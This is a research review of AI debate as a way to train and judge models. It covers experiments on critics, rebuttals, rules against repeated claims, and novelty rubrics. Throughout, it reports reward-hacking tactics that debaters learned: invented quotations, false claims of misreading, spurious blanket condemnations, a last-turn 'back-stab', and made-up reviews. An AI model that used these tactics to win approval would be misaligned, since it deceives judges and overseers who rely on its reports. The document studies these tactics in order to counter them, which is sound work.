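A short critique was enough in at least one of the published debates, where the problem was to minimise the product of two sums of ratios. The proposer worked out that one sum had to be at least about 3.62 and assumed it could equal that value. In about 75 words, the critic explained that at this value an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another debate, the proposer's answer was correct, but the critic accused the proposer of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked that case and rejected the criticism. In both debates, the critic alleged a single, specific error, which suits a tight length limit better than a flaw spread over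 a whole argument would.

### Instructions lose to rewards

The critic's default prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded, because its reward depended only on votes against the proposer. The critic prompted instead to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Both learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, and both quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won a few votes but seldom a majority.

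In a separate experiment, rewards also overrode a prompt instructing the proposer to give wrong answers convincingly. At first the proposer obeyed, at one point writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. After training, it solved the problems correctly and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, apparently because correct solutions were the easier way to win votes. This was an easy test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal a model has acquired in training.

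An instruction to debaters may therefore work in a prompted experiment but lose its effect once they train to win. Debaters were penalized for exceeding the word limit but not for ignoring the request for honesty.

### A rebuttal for a weakened judge

With the standard judge, preliminary runs showed no benefit from letting the proposer answer the critic. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. With the weakened judge, verdicts stayed most reliable when the debate had a solution, critique and rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

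In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by contrast, rebuttals changed many of the weakest judge's verdicts without making them more accurate. Those debaters were untrained, whereas Kenton's critic had learned to exploit the judge, so the proposer had more false criticism to correct.

With the weakened judge, the critic mainly bluffed. It routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and it used bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were nearly always about copying mistakes. In the rebuttal, the proposer answered with more capitals and bold type, and with accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

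One published exchange shows how a rebuttal can help. The proposer had correctly solved a problem about two numbers *x* and *y* with *xʸ* = *yˣ*. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to look closely at a piece of calculus. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard, explained what it established, and called the criticism baseless. The explanation gave the judge something to check, but the proposer could have called the criticism baseless even if the solution had been wrong.

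### Rhetoric that fits within the limit

The word limit applied to both critiques and rebuttals, but debaters still used rhetoric. Capitals and bold type use no words. In their post, Kenton and colleagues describe critics who insisted that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", which takes three words. A made-up quotation can also be short. A word limit prevents debaters from winning by volume, but it doesn't restrict which words they choose, so training will still reinforce any short tactic that works.

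Some of these tactics look easy to block with other rules. Software could remove bold type before the judge reads a speech. It could also check the critic's quotations against the proposer's solution, which is in the transcript, much as Khan's team checked quotations against stories. Kenton's team did not report trying either. False claims about the problem's requirements would be harder to catch, because they need not contain a quotation.

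The researchers are not very worried about the critic's behaviour, because developers would use the critic only in training. Afterwards they would keep only the proposer's first answer. On this view, the critic is like a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. The researchers would accept even a critic that lies, if the proposer ends up giving correct answers.

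There is some reason to think that a critic's bluffs do less harm in training than a proposer's tricks. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's bluffing halves both rates, to 40% and 20%. A correct solution is still accepted twice as often as a wrong one, so the proposer still has an incentive to be right. A proposer's trick weakens that incentive by raising the reward for wrong solutions. But if someone relies on the verdict itself, a bluff that turns the judge against a correct answer causes an error. The proposer and critic also share one set of weights, so the finished model has been trained to bluff as well as to do mathematics. Kenton's team did not test whether it also bluffs on other tasks.

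Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict did not solve the problem either. The critic improved only slowly, although it learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers trained it directly on the correct answers. They suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

### A critic that learned to attack everything

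Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The players were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the problems came from the harder part of a standard mathematics dataset. The critic spoke once in one version, and in the other it spoke again after the proposer replied.

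As in Kenton's experiment, the proposer became more accurate with a critic than without one, though less accurate than when it was rewarded for correct answers. But the judge got worse, and in the longer version its verdicts deteriorated sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly declaring it incomplete or inadequate as a proof. Wells and colleagues call this a spurious critique.

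The longer version also produced a tactic called the "back-stab". In its first speech, the critic agreed that the solution appeared correct, so the proposer had no objection to answer. In its last speech, the critic declared the solution "INCORRECT", and the proposer had no turn left to reply.

These debates already had a fixed number of turns and a cap of 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words, on each piece of writing. The turn limit made the back-stab possible, because the critic knew that its second speech would be the last. The cap was nearly four times as high as the highest one in Kenton's experiment. That might be one reason the critic did more damage, but the two experiments also differed in their models, problems and judges. Kenton's team points to another difference, that the Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training.

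Accuracy kept rising even as the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, presumably because it still rejected wrong ones more often. With a stronger judge, another copy of Qwen3-30B, the same behaviour developed more slowly and was less severe.

Wells and colleagues suggest changing the rules to penalise the critic heavily if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and to have both players submit their final statements at the same time. They have tested neither change and worry that each may just expose a subtler failure. The gain in accuracy is only preliminary evidence, because they ran each version once and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison without a critic. They also did not try keeping the critic the same throughout a run, which would have shown whether the critic needs to train.

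### Choosing the best sample instead of training

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) looked at that question without training any models. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 50,000 texts per problem. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if each player submitted the best of any number of attempts, and vary the optimization pressure on the proposer and the critic separately.

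The experiments used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and submitting the best of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs, where letting the proposer think for longer also worked better than adding a debate.

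This seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton's team, in which a critic that did not train alongside the proposer brought no improvement over the baseline. Both results may be right, because a proposer in training can learn what a fixed critic always misses, while one that only picks from 50 existing solutions cannot. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia's post, much of the critic's benefit came from averaging over many critiques of the same solution, which a single debate would not provide.

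One published example shows how little it can take to move a judge. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a network with two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. The true value is 5, because the first move always reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four moves on average. A weak critique also gave 6, with the conclusion that the formula happened to be right in this case, and the judge put the chance that the solution was correct at 59%. A stronger critique gave the true value as 4 and presented this one counterexample as decisive, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The stronger critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value. The judge had to answer with a single word and no reasoning, so it could not have checked either claim.

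Arcadia Alignment's method takes less compute than training and makes it easier to see which speech is responsible for an effect. But it cannot show how rhetoric develops, because it only finds speeches the model would already write. It also treats each problem separately, so a critic cannot learn that one attack works on every problem.

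## Rules against repeated claims

Training reinforces whatever wins votes, and repeating a point is one of the easiest things a debater can try because it takes no new evidence. A judge who mistakes each repeat for new evidence becomes too confident. In the earlier calculation, for example, one claim made three times outweighed a stronger quotation. The people running a debate can tell debaters not to repeat themselves, delete the repeats before the judge reads the debate, or leave them in and mark them.

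### Three versions of the rule in one debate

Suppose a judge who can't see a story has to decide whether Ines, a gardener, knew about a tunnel that starts in the cellar. Alice argues that she did and quotes the line "Ines kept the cellar key on her belt." Bob argues that she didn't and quotes a line about Ines never going below the stairs.

In the next round, Alice quotes the line about the key again. She then says that the only means of getting into the cellar hung at Ines's waist, which is the same claim in different words. Bob quotes the line too, but only to point out, in what may be the most useful sentence in the debate, that it comes from the last chapter, a year after the villagers filled in the tunnel.

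| Passage in round two | Is it redundant? | Software that matches exact words | Software that matches meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice quotes the line about the key again | Yes | Flags it | Flags it |
| Alice rewords the line | Yes | Misses it | Probably flags it |
| Bob quotes the line to explain when it happened | No | Flags it | May flag it |

**Debaters can be told not to repeat claims.** If Alice follows this instruction, she has to make a different argument or move on, but nothing forces her to follow it. Bob might also take the instruction too literally and avoid quoting the claim he needs to rebut.

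If software deleted exact repeats, the judge would read Alice's reworded claim but not Bob's quotation of the line, so the rule would do more harm than good. Software that compared each debater only with their own earlier speeches would keep Bob's quotation. But if Alice quoted the line again to argue that "kept" implies years of possession, the software would delete a legitimate defence of her evidence.

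**Marking repeats.** The judge reads everything, with Alice's two repeats marked as already made in round one. A mistaken mark does less damage than a mistaken deletion because Bob's reply stays visible. But marking only helps if the judge pays attention to the marks.

An experiment by Khan and colleagues suggests that instructions can teach AI judges to heed verification marks. The researchers altered the marks on quotations in finished debates on 150 questions. With the original judge prompt, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the marks. With a stricter prompt, accuracy was high when the researchers marked the wrong side's quotations as unverified, and low when they did this to the right side. A judge that heeds marks can therefore be misled by false ones, so marking repeated claims would still require a reliable way to identify them.

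American courts offer a precedent for deleting repeated claims. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as "needlessly presenting cumulative evidence" substantially outweigh its value. A court might refuse to hear a tenth witness to a fact that nine others have established. But the rule leaves the decision to a judge, who can ask what the tenth witness would add, and software that compares sentences cannot do that.

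### Telling debaters not to repeat

The debaters' prompt in Khan's experiment discouraged repeated quotations. It also listed the judge's supposed criteria, which included points for new arguments and "Deductions for unverified quotes and repeating arguments." The AI judge's own prompt did not mention repetition, so any penalty was left to the judge's discretion.

Debaters, especially weaker ones, still repeated quotations. In the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer often did this, but the researchers did not report how many of these debates involved repetition.

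They also never removed the instruction about repeated quotations to see what difference it made. The closest they came was testing the whole list of judging criteria. Adding it slightly improved Claude 2.1's success against other debaters but did not improve GPT-4-Turbo's. That comparison measured persuasiveness, not repetition or judge accuracy.

Giving debaters a different task in each round may work better than telling them not to repeat themselves. Khan's prompts told debaters to present their case in round one, criticise their opponent's in round two and reply to criticism in round three. The researchers noticed that without this advice, debaters often repeated their arguments or built on their own case instead of attacking the other side's. The model that criticised some debaters' drafts also checked for repeated quotations.

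Other teams have used similar instructions. Carro and colleagues told debaters not to end a speech with a summary, since more rounds would follow, and Khan's prompt had the same rule. The rule bans only the most predictable kind of repetition, but it is easy to follow and saves words. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) had debaters argue about errors in a model's response, using a prompt that banned duplicate quotations and warned of penalties for repetition.

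### An experiment that varied the instruction

Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, measured what such instructions do to the speeches. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, debated 71 motions from a university debating championship in six languages. Each debate had eight turns, with two models on each side. Lai measured repetition in four steps:

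1. A separate model splits each speech into between one and four claims.
2. An embedding model converts each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Software compares each claim with every claim from earlier turns and keeps the highest similarity score, where 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.
4. The score for the speech is the average over its claims.

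If a speech makes two claims, and the closest earlier claims score 0.9 and 0.5, the speech scores 0.7. The English debates averaged 0.662 and the Chinese ones 0.708. Most of that gap disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, so the gap may reflect the embedding model more than the debaters.

Lai then added instructions to the debaters' prompts. The table shows how much the average score changed with the main embedding model.

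| Instruction | Motions | Change in English | Change in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diversity:** add at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect on someone, or trade-off, and don't merely restate earlier points | 71 | −0.022 | −0.020 |
| **Strong novelty:** silently review the whole debate first, restate nothing even in different words, and add something new | 10 | −0.029 | −0.027 |
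| **Targeted clash:** find the most important unresolved disagreement and say something new about it | 10 | Lower (no figure given) | Lower (no figure given) |

The reductions are real but small. Strong novelty lowered the English score by 0.029, about 4% of the average in the full set of debates. It is hard to tell how many repeated claims that represents, because different arguments about the same motion already have much in common. Lai ran the strong-novelty and targeted-clash debates three times on each of the ten motions, but that is too few to show which instruction works best.

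Targeted clash seems the most promising rule for a debate with a correct answer. A debater who must say something new every turn may resort to weak or invented arguments after using the best evidence. Targeted clash carries the same risk, but it at least directs the new material to the point that decides the verdict.

Gemini 3.5 Flash rated 284 of Lai's English and Chinese debates for quality on a scale of 1 to 10. The debates did not test a judge's accuracy, because the motions were policy questions with no correct answer and nobody picked a winner. Debates with more repetition tended to get lower ratings. The diversity instruction raised the rating for argument development by 0.90 points in English and 0.96 in Chinese. It raised the rating for the quality of the final arguments by 0.76 points in English and 0.27 in Chinese, but the Chinese gain could be due to chance.

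The instruction also made the debates longer, by 24% in English and 30% in Chinese, because debaters had a fixed number of sentences and wrote longer ones. Some of the higher ratings may therefore reflect the extra material, or a preference for length, rather than the absence of repetition. Under a strict word limit, debaters could not have added new points by writing longer sentences.

### Can software recognise a duplicate?

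Two annotators compared each of 200 claims with its closest earlier claim. Lai estimates from their labels that 21% of claims in the English debates and 17% in the Chinese debates substantively repeated an earlier one. More than half repeated an earlier claim at least in part. A rule against repetition could therefore apply to many claims, even with recent models.

Finding the repeats automatically is much harder. When a pair that the annotators called a substantive repetition was compared with a pair that they didn't, the similarity score was higher for the repetition only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An AI model that read both claims did better, at 81%, but it labelled only 3 of the 200 pairs as substantive repetitions, compared with 39 for the annotators.

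The most similar pairs of claims are not always the most redundant. Lai took 200 pairs from the top tenth of similarity scores and had a model label the role of the later claim in each pair.

| What the later claim did | English | Chinese | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated the earlier claim | 40% | 17% | 28.5% |
| Answered or rebutted it | 28% | 42% | 35% |
| Refined or extended it | 32% | 41% | 36.5% |

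If these labels are right, automatically deleting every claim in the top tenth would remove about five useful claims for every two redundant ones. Lai checked only 20 of the labels by hand, and the same model had rarely labeled claims as repeats in the earlier comparison, so the true share of restatements may be higher.

A stricter threshold would not fully solve the problem. In one Chinese debate, a reply that turned an opponent's argument about specialised funds against them scored 0.759. In another, a restatement of the point that subscriptions take ownership away from customers scored only slightly higher, at 0.778. Two opponents in an Arabic debate made almost the same assertion about legal expertise and excluding the poor, and the pair scored 0.953. A filter that deleted the second assertion would hide from the judge that the two sides agreed.

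The AI model saw only the two claims, without the speeches around them. A stronger model given the whole debate might tell a rebuttal from a repeat more reliably. Until someone shows that it can, marking repeats is safer than deleting them.

### Does repetition persuade judges?

People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) summarises the original 1977 experiment, in which students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. They rated statements that appeared in more than one session as more likely to be true, whether or not they were. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

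According to a review cited in *CogBias* (2026), the average effect in earlier experiments was half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 69% of new ones. The effect can appear even when a statement contradicts what people already know.

Debate has several of the conditions that favour the effect. Experimenters typically use statements that are neither obviously true nor obviously false, such as the claim that orchids grew wild in every continent. Claims about a story are usually like this to a judge who can't see the story. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the effect grows with more repetitions and shrinks with more time between reading a statement and rating it. A debate judge may read the same claim three times in ten minutes. However, the experiments had no opponent to contest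 the statement or point out that it was only a repeat.

The same paper describes a possible remedy. In some research, people who had to judge a statement's truth when they first read it did not rate it higher later. Debate judges could therefore assess each claim as soon as a debater makes it. But the students in the 1977 experiment also rated the statements every time and still showed the effect, so this remedy doesn't seem reliable.

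Language models differ in how they respond to repeated statements. In an early test, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave repeated statements higher truth ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues repeated the test on four newer but small models. Each model played a social media user and read five short news feeds, with one statement appearing in all five. It then rated that statement and three new ones on a scale of 1 to 7.

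| Model | Effect of repetition on ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Higher for truth in particular |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Higher for truth, and also for importance, interest and sentiment |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Slightly higher for truth, lower on some of the other scales |
| GPT-5-nano | No effect on truth |

For the three models whose judgments of truth were affected by repetition, the effect was larger for statements they would otherwise have doubted. This is a weakness in a judge, because a debater defending the wrong answer will often have to rely on claims that seem doubtful at first. Metales and colleagues' experiment on reprinted news reports found a similar split between models.

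Neither experiment involved a debate, and the models that repetition swayed were much weaker than current ones. A rule against repetition might help some judges a great deal and others not at all. Anyone planning to use such a rule could first test the judge on debates that differ only in whether a claim appears once or three times.

### Filters that remove repeated messages

Software already exists to delete redundant messages in panels of AI models like the one Shu studied, where the text grows quickly because every model reads all the others' answers. *S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three models calculating how much laundry a hotel has. Two correctly get 1,200 pieces by almost the same working, and the third gets 720. Without a filter, the third model has to read almost the same solution twice.

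With the filter, each model receives only answers that differ from its own and from those it has already received. If no such answers remain, it produces no output in that round. On five sets of questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the system used 84% to 94.5% fewer tokens than an ordinary panel, with accuracy losses below 2%.

Zeng and colleagues designed and tested the filter as a way to reduce computation. No judge took part, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. The system also divided the models into groups and kept only the previous round's messages, so the small change in accuracy reflects those choices as well as the removal of duplicates.

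The main version of the filter could not work in a debate between two sides. It treats two messages as duplicates if they give the same final answer, and everything Alice writes defends the same answer. It would therefore delete all her speeches after the first, including her replies to Bob. Zeng's team also describes a version that uses an embedding model to compare the text of the messages, but it would have the same difficulty with rebuttals as Lai's similarity score.

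### The untested part of the rule

No published experiment appears to have tested whether removing or marking repeated claims in a debate changes a judge's verdicts. Instructions not to repeat claims have somewhat better support, because Lai showed that they change the speeches, but nobody has shown that they make judges more accurate.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Michael and colleagues' debates between copies of GPT-4 would suit it because they contain many repeated quotations. People could identify the repeats instead of unreliable software. Some judges would then read the original debates, some would read them with the repeats marked, and others with the repeats deleted. Deletion also shortens a debate, so the marked version is needed to separate the effect of repetition from that of length.

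A second experiment would have to tell the debaters about the rule before they wrote. They might then look for new evidence, or they might learn to reword the old evidence well enough to get past the filter.

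## Scoring rubrics that reward new evidence

The people running a debate can use a rubric that rewards only new facts and inferences, rather than find and delete repeated claims.

A judge can apply such a rubric before giving a verdict, developers can use its scores to reward debaters during training, and researchers can use it to discard poor debates before anyone judges them. If the rubric credits irrelevant facts, a judge who applies it may get one debate wrong, but a debater trained on it will learn to supply irrelevant facts in every debate. Screening removes poor debates, but it doesn't help the judge choose between the two sides in the debates that remain.

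### A sample rule

A simple version of the rule gives one point for each relevant fact that nobody has yet stated and one for each new inference from facts already in the debate. Length, tone and restatement earn no points.

Take the debate about whether Ines, the gardener, knew about the tunnel under the cellar. Alice has already quoted the line about the cellar key on Ines's belt, and Bob has quoted the line about her never going below the stairs. Here is how the rule would score their next speeches:

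| Speaker | Statement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | No careful reader could doubt that Ines knew | 0 (assurance) |
| Alice | The key to the cellar hung at her waist | 0 (the same fact reworded) |
| Bob | The line about the key comes from the last chapter | 1 (new fact) |
| Bob | The villagers had filled in the tunnel a year earlier | 1 (new fact) |
| Bob | Having the key by then is no sign that she knew about the tunnel | 1 (new inference) |

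Bob wins the round 3–0, which seems right. But another scorer might count the chapter and the date as one fact and give Bob 2. A debater could exploit this ambiguity by splitting one fact across several sentences. Bob would also score 3 if he had invented the date, so the rule needs a quotation check too.

Counting facts can also favour the less likely answer, because it ignores how strong each fact is. Suppose Alice has one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of her answer, and Bob has three independent pieces with a ratio of 1.5 each in favour of his. Starting from even odds, a judge should end at 20 to 1.5³, or about 20 to 3.4. Alice's answer is then 86% likely, but the sample rule would give Bob the win by three points to one.

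### Higher novelty scores without higher accuracy

Bao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Sharing*, scored novelty in a panel of four AI models that answered questions, read one another's answers and revised their own over five rounds. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated the replies from 1 to 10 on three qualities:

- **Rebuttal precision:** the reply finds a specific error in another model's argument and explains what follows from it.
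- **Evidence independence:** the model changes or keeps its answer because of reasoning, not because others agree.
- **Novel contribution:** the reply adds something relevant, such as a reasoning step, a counterexample, a missing condition or a concrete check. Repetition and paraphrase score low.

The researchers used these scores only to analyse the replies afterwards. The scores did not affect any answer or reward.

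They compared an ordinary panel with two variants. In the first, they prompted the models to evaluate the other answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions. In the second, called TrueMAD, each model also wrote separate advice to each of the other three before they revised their answers. The table gives the average novelty score, followed by the models' accuracy after the last round.

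| Panel | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.76; 29.8% | 3.36; 54.1% | 3.11; 77.9% |
| Told to evaluate and respond | 3.13; 30.4% | 4.36; 55.3% | 5.17; 78.0% |
| TrueMAD | 3.12; 35.4% | 4.23; 58.0% | 5.12; 79.3% |

On the questions about misconceptions, the stronger prompt raised the novelty score by about two points but barely changed accuracy. TrueMAD was more accurate than the stronger prompt on all three sets of questions. Its novelty scores were slightly lower, but it scored higher on rebuttal precision and evidence independence, so a debate rubric might work better if it rewarded precise replies rather than new material.

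That is only suggestive, since it rests on three sets of questions. TrueMAD also needed 12 extra model calls before each revision, but it still beat two panels that used the same number of calls for undirected notes or self-criticism, by an average of 2.6 and 3.2 points. The models in these tests were not defending assigned sides. Rewarding a debater for its novelty score would create an incentive for replies that only look new.

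### A training reward for new support

The closest thing to a novelty rule in training comes from research agents, AI models that search the web, read pages and write a report. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, trained one with a rubric for each question that listed what a good report should contain. The training system kept a separate record, for each item on the list, of the support the agent had already found. Each time the agent read a page, the system did the following:

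1. An AI judge compared the page with the record for each item and scored how much support it added.
2. An item scored zero if the page added nothing to its record.
3. The sum of the item scores became the credit for reading that page.
4. The system added the new support to the records before judging the next page.

Suppose one rubric item covers a drug's side effects. A page listing nausea and headaches would earn credit. A second page reporting that patients felt sick and had sore heads should earn nothing, because it repeats the first, but a third page giving the frequency of each effect could earn some. The agent also received credit for searches that led it to useful pages.

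Zero credit works as a penalty here because training compares each step with the average for other attempts at the same question. If four steps earn 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.1, so the step that earned 0 is about 1.3 standard deviations below average. Training makes that step less likely unless the report as a whole does well enough to make up for the low score.

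The agent averaged 61.7 out of 100 on four tests of report quality. The same base model averaged 58.2 when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which gave every step in an attempt the same credit for the final report. This is encouraging evidence that a model can learn from a reward for new support, but Zhu and colleagues measured report quality. Their agent had no opponent and no judge gave a verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward would make verdicts more accurate.

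Two features of the method would be hard to reproduce in a debate. First, the credit went to text retrieved from the web, so the agent could not earn it by rewording its own claims, but in a debate the judge scores text that the debater wrote. Second, the rubric came with a list of what a good answer needed, and someone supervising a debate because they can't answer the question may not be able to write that list.

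If both debaters earn points for new facts, both can gain by exchanging trivia, and neither has much reason to attack the other. Rewarding each debater with its own score minus its opponent's would give them a reason to compete. If Alice scores 2 and Bob scores 3, for example, Alice would receive −1 and Bob 1.

### Ranked criteria for judges

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, the researchers told the debaters that the judge would ignore style and presentation and assess five things: direct engagement with the opponent, the quality of the evidence, logical validity, whether each side answered the other's main arguments, and how well it compared the importance of the arguments.

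The criteria ranked specific statistics, named examples and verifiable cases with dates or numbers highest, followed by expert testimony with a clear source, then general examples and unsupported theory. They also penalised debaters who made new arguments without engaging with their opponent's points, which is a sensible correction to a rule that rewards novelty alone.

Six AI judges, two copies each of three models, decided 60 debates. They were unanimous in only 38.3% of them. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of the debates, although the researchers had tried to balance the topics. The researchers could not explain the imbalance and did not rely on the verdicts for their main findings.

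The criteria may have improved the judging, but this experiment can't show whether they did, because the debates concerned policy proposals with no correct answer and the researchers did not run a version without the criteria. Debaters could also exploit the ranking by inventing statistics with dates attached. These look just like real ones, so a judge who cannot check them may put them in the top rank.

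### Manipulative debates that passed a quality screen

Liu and colleagues used a rubric to screen their detective debates before any participant read them. They adapted it from Public Forum, a style of competitive debating. An AI judge gave each side between 1 and 5 points, in half-point steps, for each of six qualities:

| Quality | What earned points |
|---|---|
| Written clarity | Clear, fluent and confident writing |
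| Organisation | A speech that was easy to follow |
| Evidence | Relevant support grounded in the facts |
| Argumentation | Logic, rebuttal and comparison of the arguments |
| Responsiveness | Direct answers to the opponent |
| Conduct | Respectful and fair behaviour |

Both sides had to score at least 27 out of 30. If either fell short, the researchers regenerated the debate using the AI judge's feedback until it passed. Every debate that participants read had therefore met a standard the researchers labelled "excellent". This included debates in which one side argued from a straw man or restated plain facts in jargon, and that planted rhetoric still shifted human verdicts.

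A side needs 27 out of 30 points to pass, so one with full marks on the other five qualities could pass with only 2 out of 5 for argumentation or for evidence. Clarity, organisation and conduct make up half of the available points, and the clarity score explicitly rewards a confident tone, which is one of the things a safeguard should counteract. Separate minimum scores for evidence and argumentation would partly fix this.

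This is a warning about relying on a general quality score, but it doesn't test a novelty rubric, since none of the six criteria covered whether a point was new. Participants also didn't use the rubric to reach their verdicts. Nobody judged the debates that failed the screen, so it may have removed some that were even more misleading.

A novelty rubric should give Liu's jargon version of a speech the same score as the plain version, but it would score the verbose version higher because it adds a reason. Some of that extra credit would be deserved, but a debater arguing for the wrong answer would get it too.

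### Telling the judge to ignore rhetoric

A much simpler approach is to instruct the judge directly. Kenton and colleagues put the line "Ignore persuasive language" in the judge's prompt for all their debate formats and for the baseline without a critic. When the proposer could rebut the critic, they also told the judge to ignore who had spoken last.

Despite the instruction, the baseline judge believed reviews that the proposer had made up and attributed to Bob, even though the prompt stated that Bob was not in the transcript. A fake review looks more like a check than an attempt to persuade, so a judge could try to follow the instruction and still be fooled.

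Kenton's team didn't run any version without the line. It may have slowed the reward hacking or done nothing at all.

The same prompt had a more specific rule, which told the judge to mark a solution wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem from outside the problem without proving it. This gives the judge something definite to check and removes the benefit of citing an impressive or nonexistent result, but it also rejects some correct solutions. The researchers did not test this rule separately either, though some evidence suggests that specific instructions can work. When Khan's team gave AI judges a stricter prompt about unverified quotations, the judges began to heed the verification marks. "Persuasive language" has no such mark, and most of Liu's participants could not say which side had used the planted rhetoric.

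### Checklists and the evidence from courts

A checklist tells judges what to check instead of what to ignore. Liu and colleagues suggest that before reaching a verdict, judges should assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and how each side has answered the other's arguments. They say this idea needs testing.

Liu's team takes the idea partly from *Blinking on the Bench*, a 2007 law article by Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich about how trial judges decide cases. As the team summarises it, the article documents that judges are prone to quick, intuitive thinking and proposes remedies such as using checklists and considering several factors in a structured way. The team adds that such measures have reduced the variation in decisions between judges.

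Less variation between judges is useful in court, where similar cases should have similar outcomes, but it doesn't show that the judges are more accurate. If five of ten judges pick the wrong suspect, a checklist that leads all ten to the wrong suspect removes the variation but makes the judgments worse. A debate experiment could test whether a checklist improves accuracy by using detective stories, which have known answers, unlike most court cases.

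The simplest test would be to have new judges evaluate the 68 debates that Liu's team has released, and to give half of the judges a checklist. Judging by the uncertainty in the original result, the test would need roughly 2,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference if the checklist halved the effect of the rhetoric, and about 650 in each group if it removed the effect entirely.

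A checklist can also become a formality. A judge already persuaded by one side may tick "well supported" for it, and an AI judge can fill in a table of checks without doing the checks, as one did in the programming debates run by Elasky's team. Asking the judge to quote the sentence that supports each tick would make this harder and leave a record that others could inspect.

### Objections to paying for novelty

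A debater rewarded for new facts could add one in every speech, because a long story contains hundreds of unmentioned facts, most of them useless for answering the question. Such facts can sway some judges. One small model, for example, treated the confirmation of a true but irrelevant statement as a reason to trust the debater who made it.

Awarding points only for relevant facts would require someone to decide which facts are relevant. Measuring relevance by how far each fact moves the judge would reward persuasion again, which the rubric is meant to avoid. Zhu's team could rely on a list of requirements written in advance. In a debate, the opponent could challenge a fact's relevance and the judge could withhold the point, but this would use up part of the opponent's word budget and still depend on the judge. Deducting a point for each irrelevant fact would discourage padding, but it would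 also discourage debaters from raising evidence whose importance is hard to explain.

Another objection is that a good argument may not need a new fact. In the debate about counting primes, Bob wins by pointing out that 15 is 3 × 5, which anyone could have worked out. In Kenton's debates, the judge could already see the solution, and the critic's job was to find a mistake in it. A rule that rewarded only new facts would give these contributions no credit. If training treated zero credit as below average, as Zhu's did, the rule could teach debaters to stop making them.

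Bao's definition of novelty avoids this by including reasoning steps, counterexamples and checks, and the sample rule does so by rewarding inferences. However, bad inferences also count as new. Kenton's critic learned to invent quotations and misreadings, and a scorer who did not recognise them as false would credit every one.

Rewarding new evidence also disadvantages a debater who presents the decisive evidence first. If Alice cites a confession in the first round, she may have nothing to add in later rounds, while Bob keeps earning points for minor details. She might score higher by holding the confession back. Scoring all the evidence at the end, by strength instead of by number, removes this incentive, but it makes the rubric much harder to apply because the scorer has to do most of the judge's job.

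A rubric that rewards new evidence in every speech would reward a debater for saving a misleading quotation until the last one, when the opponent has no chance to answer it. Competitive debating formats often bar new evidence at that stage for this reason, and Liu and colleagues barred it from both rebuttals. The critic in the experiment by Wells and colleagues learned a similar tactic, agreeing with a solution at first and condemning it only in its final speech.

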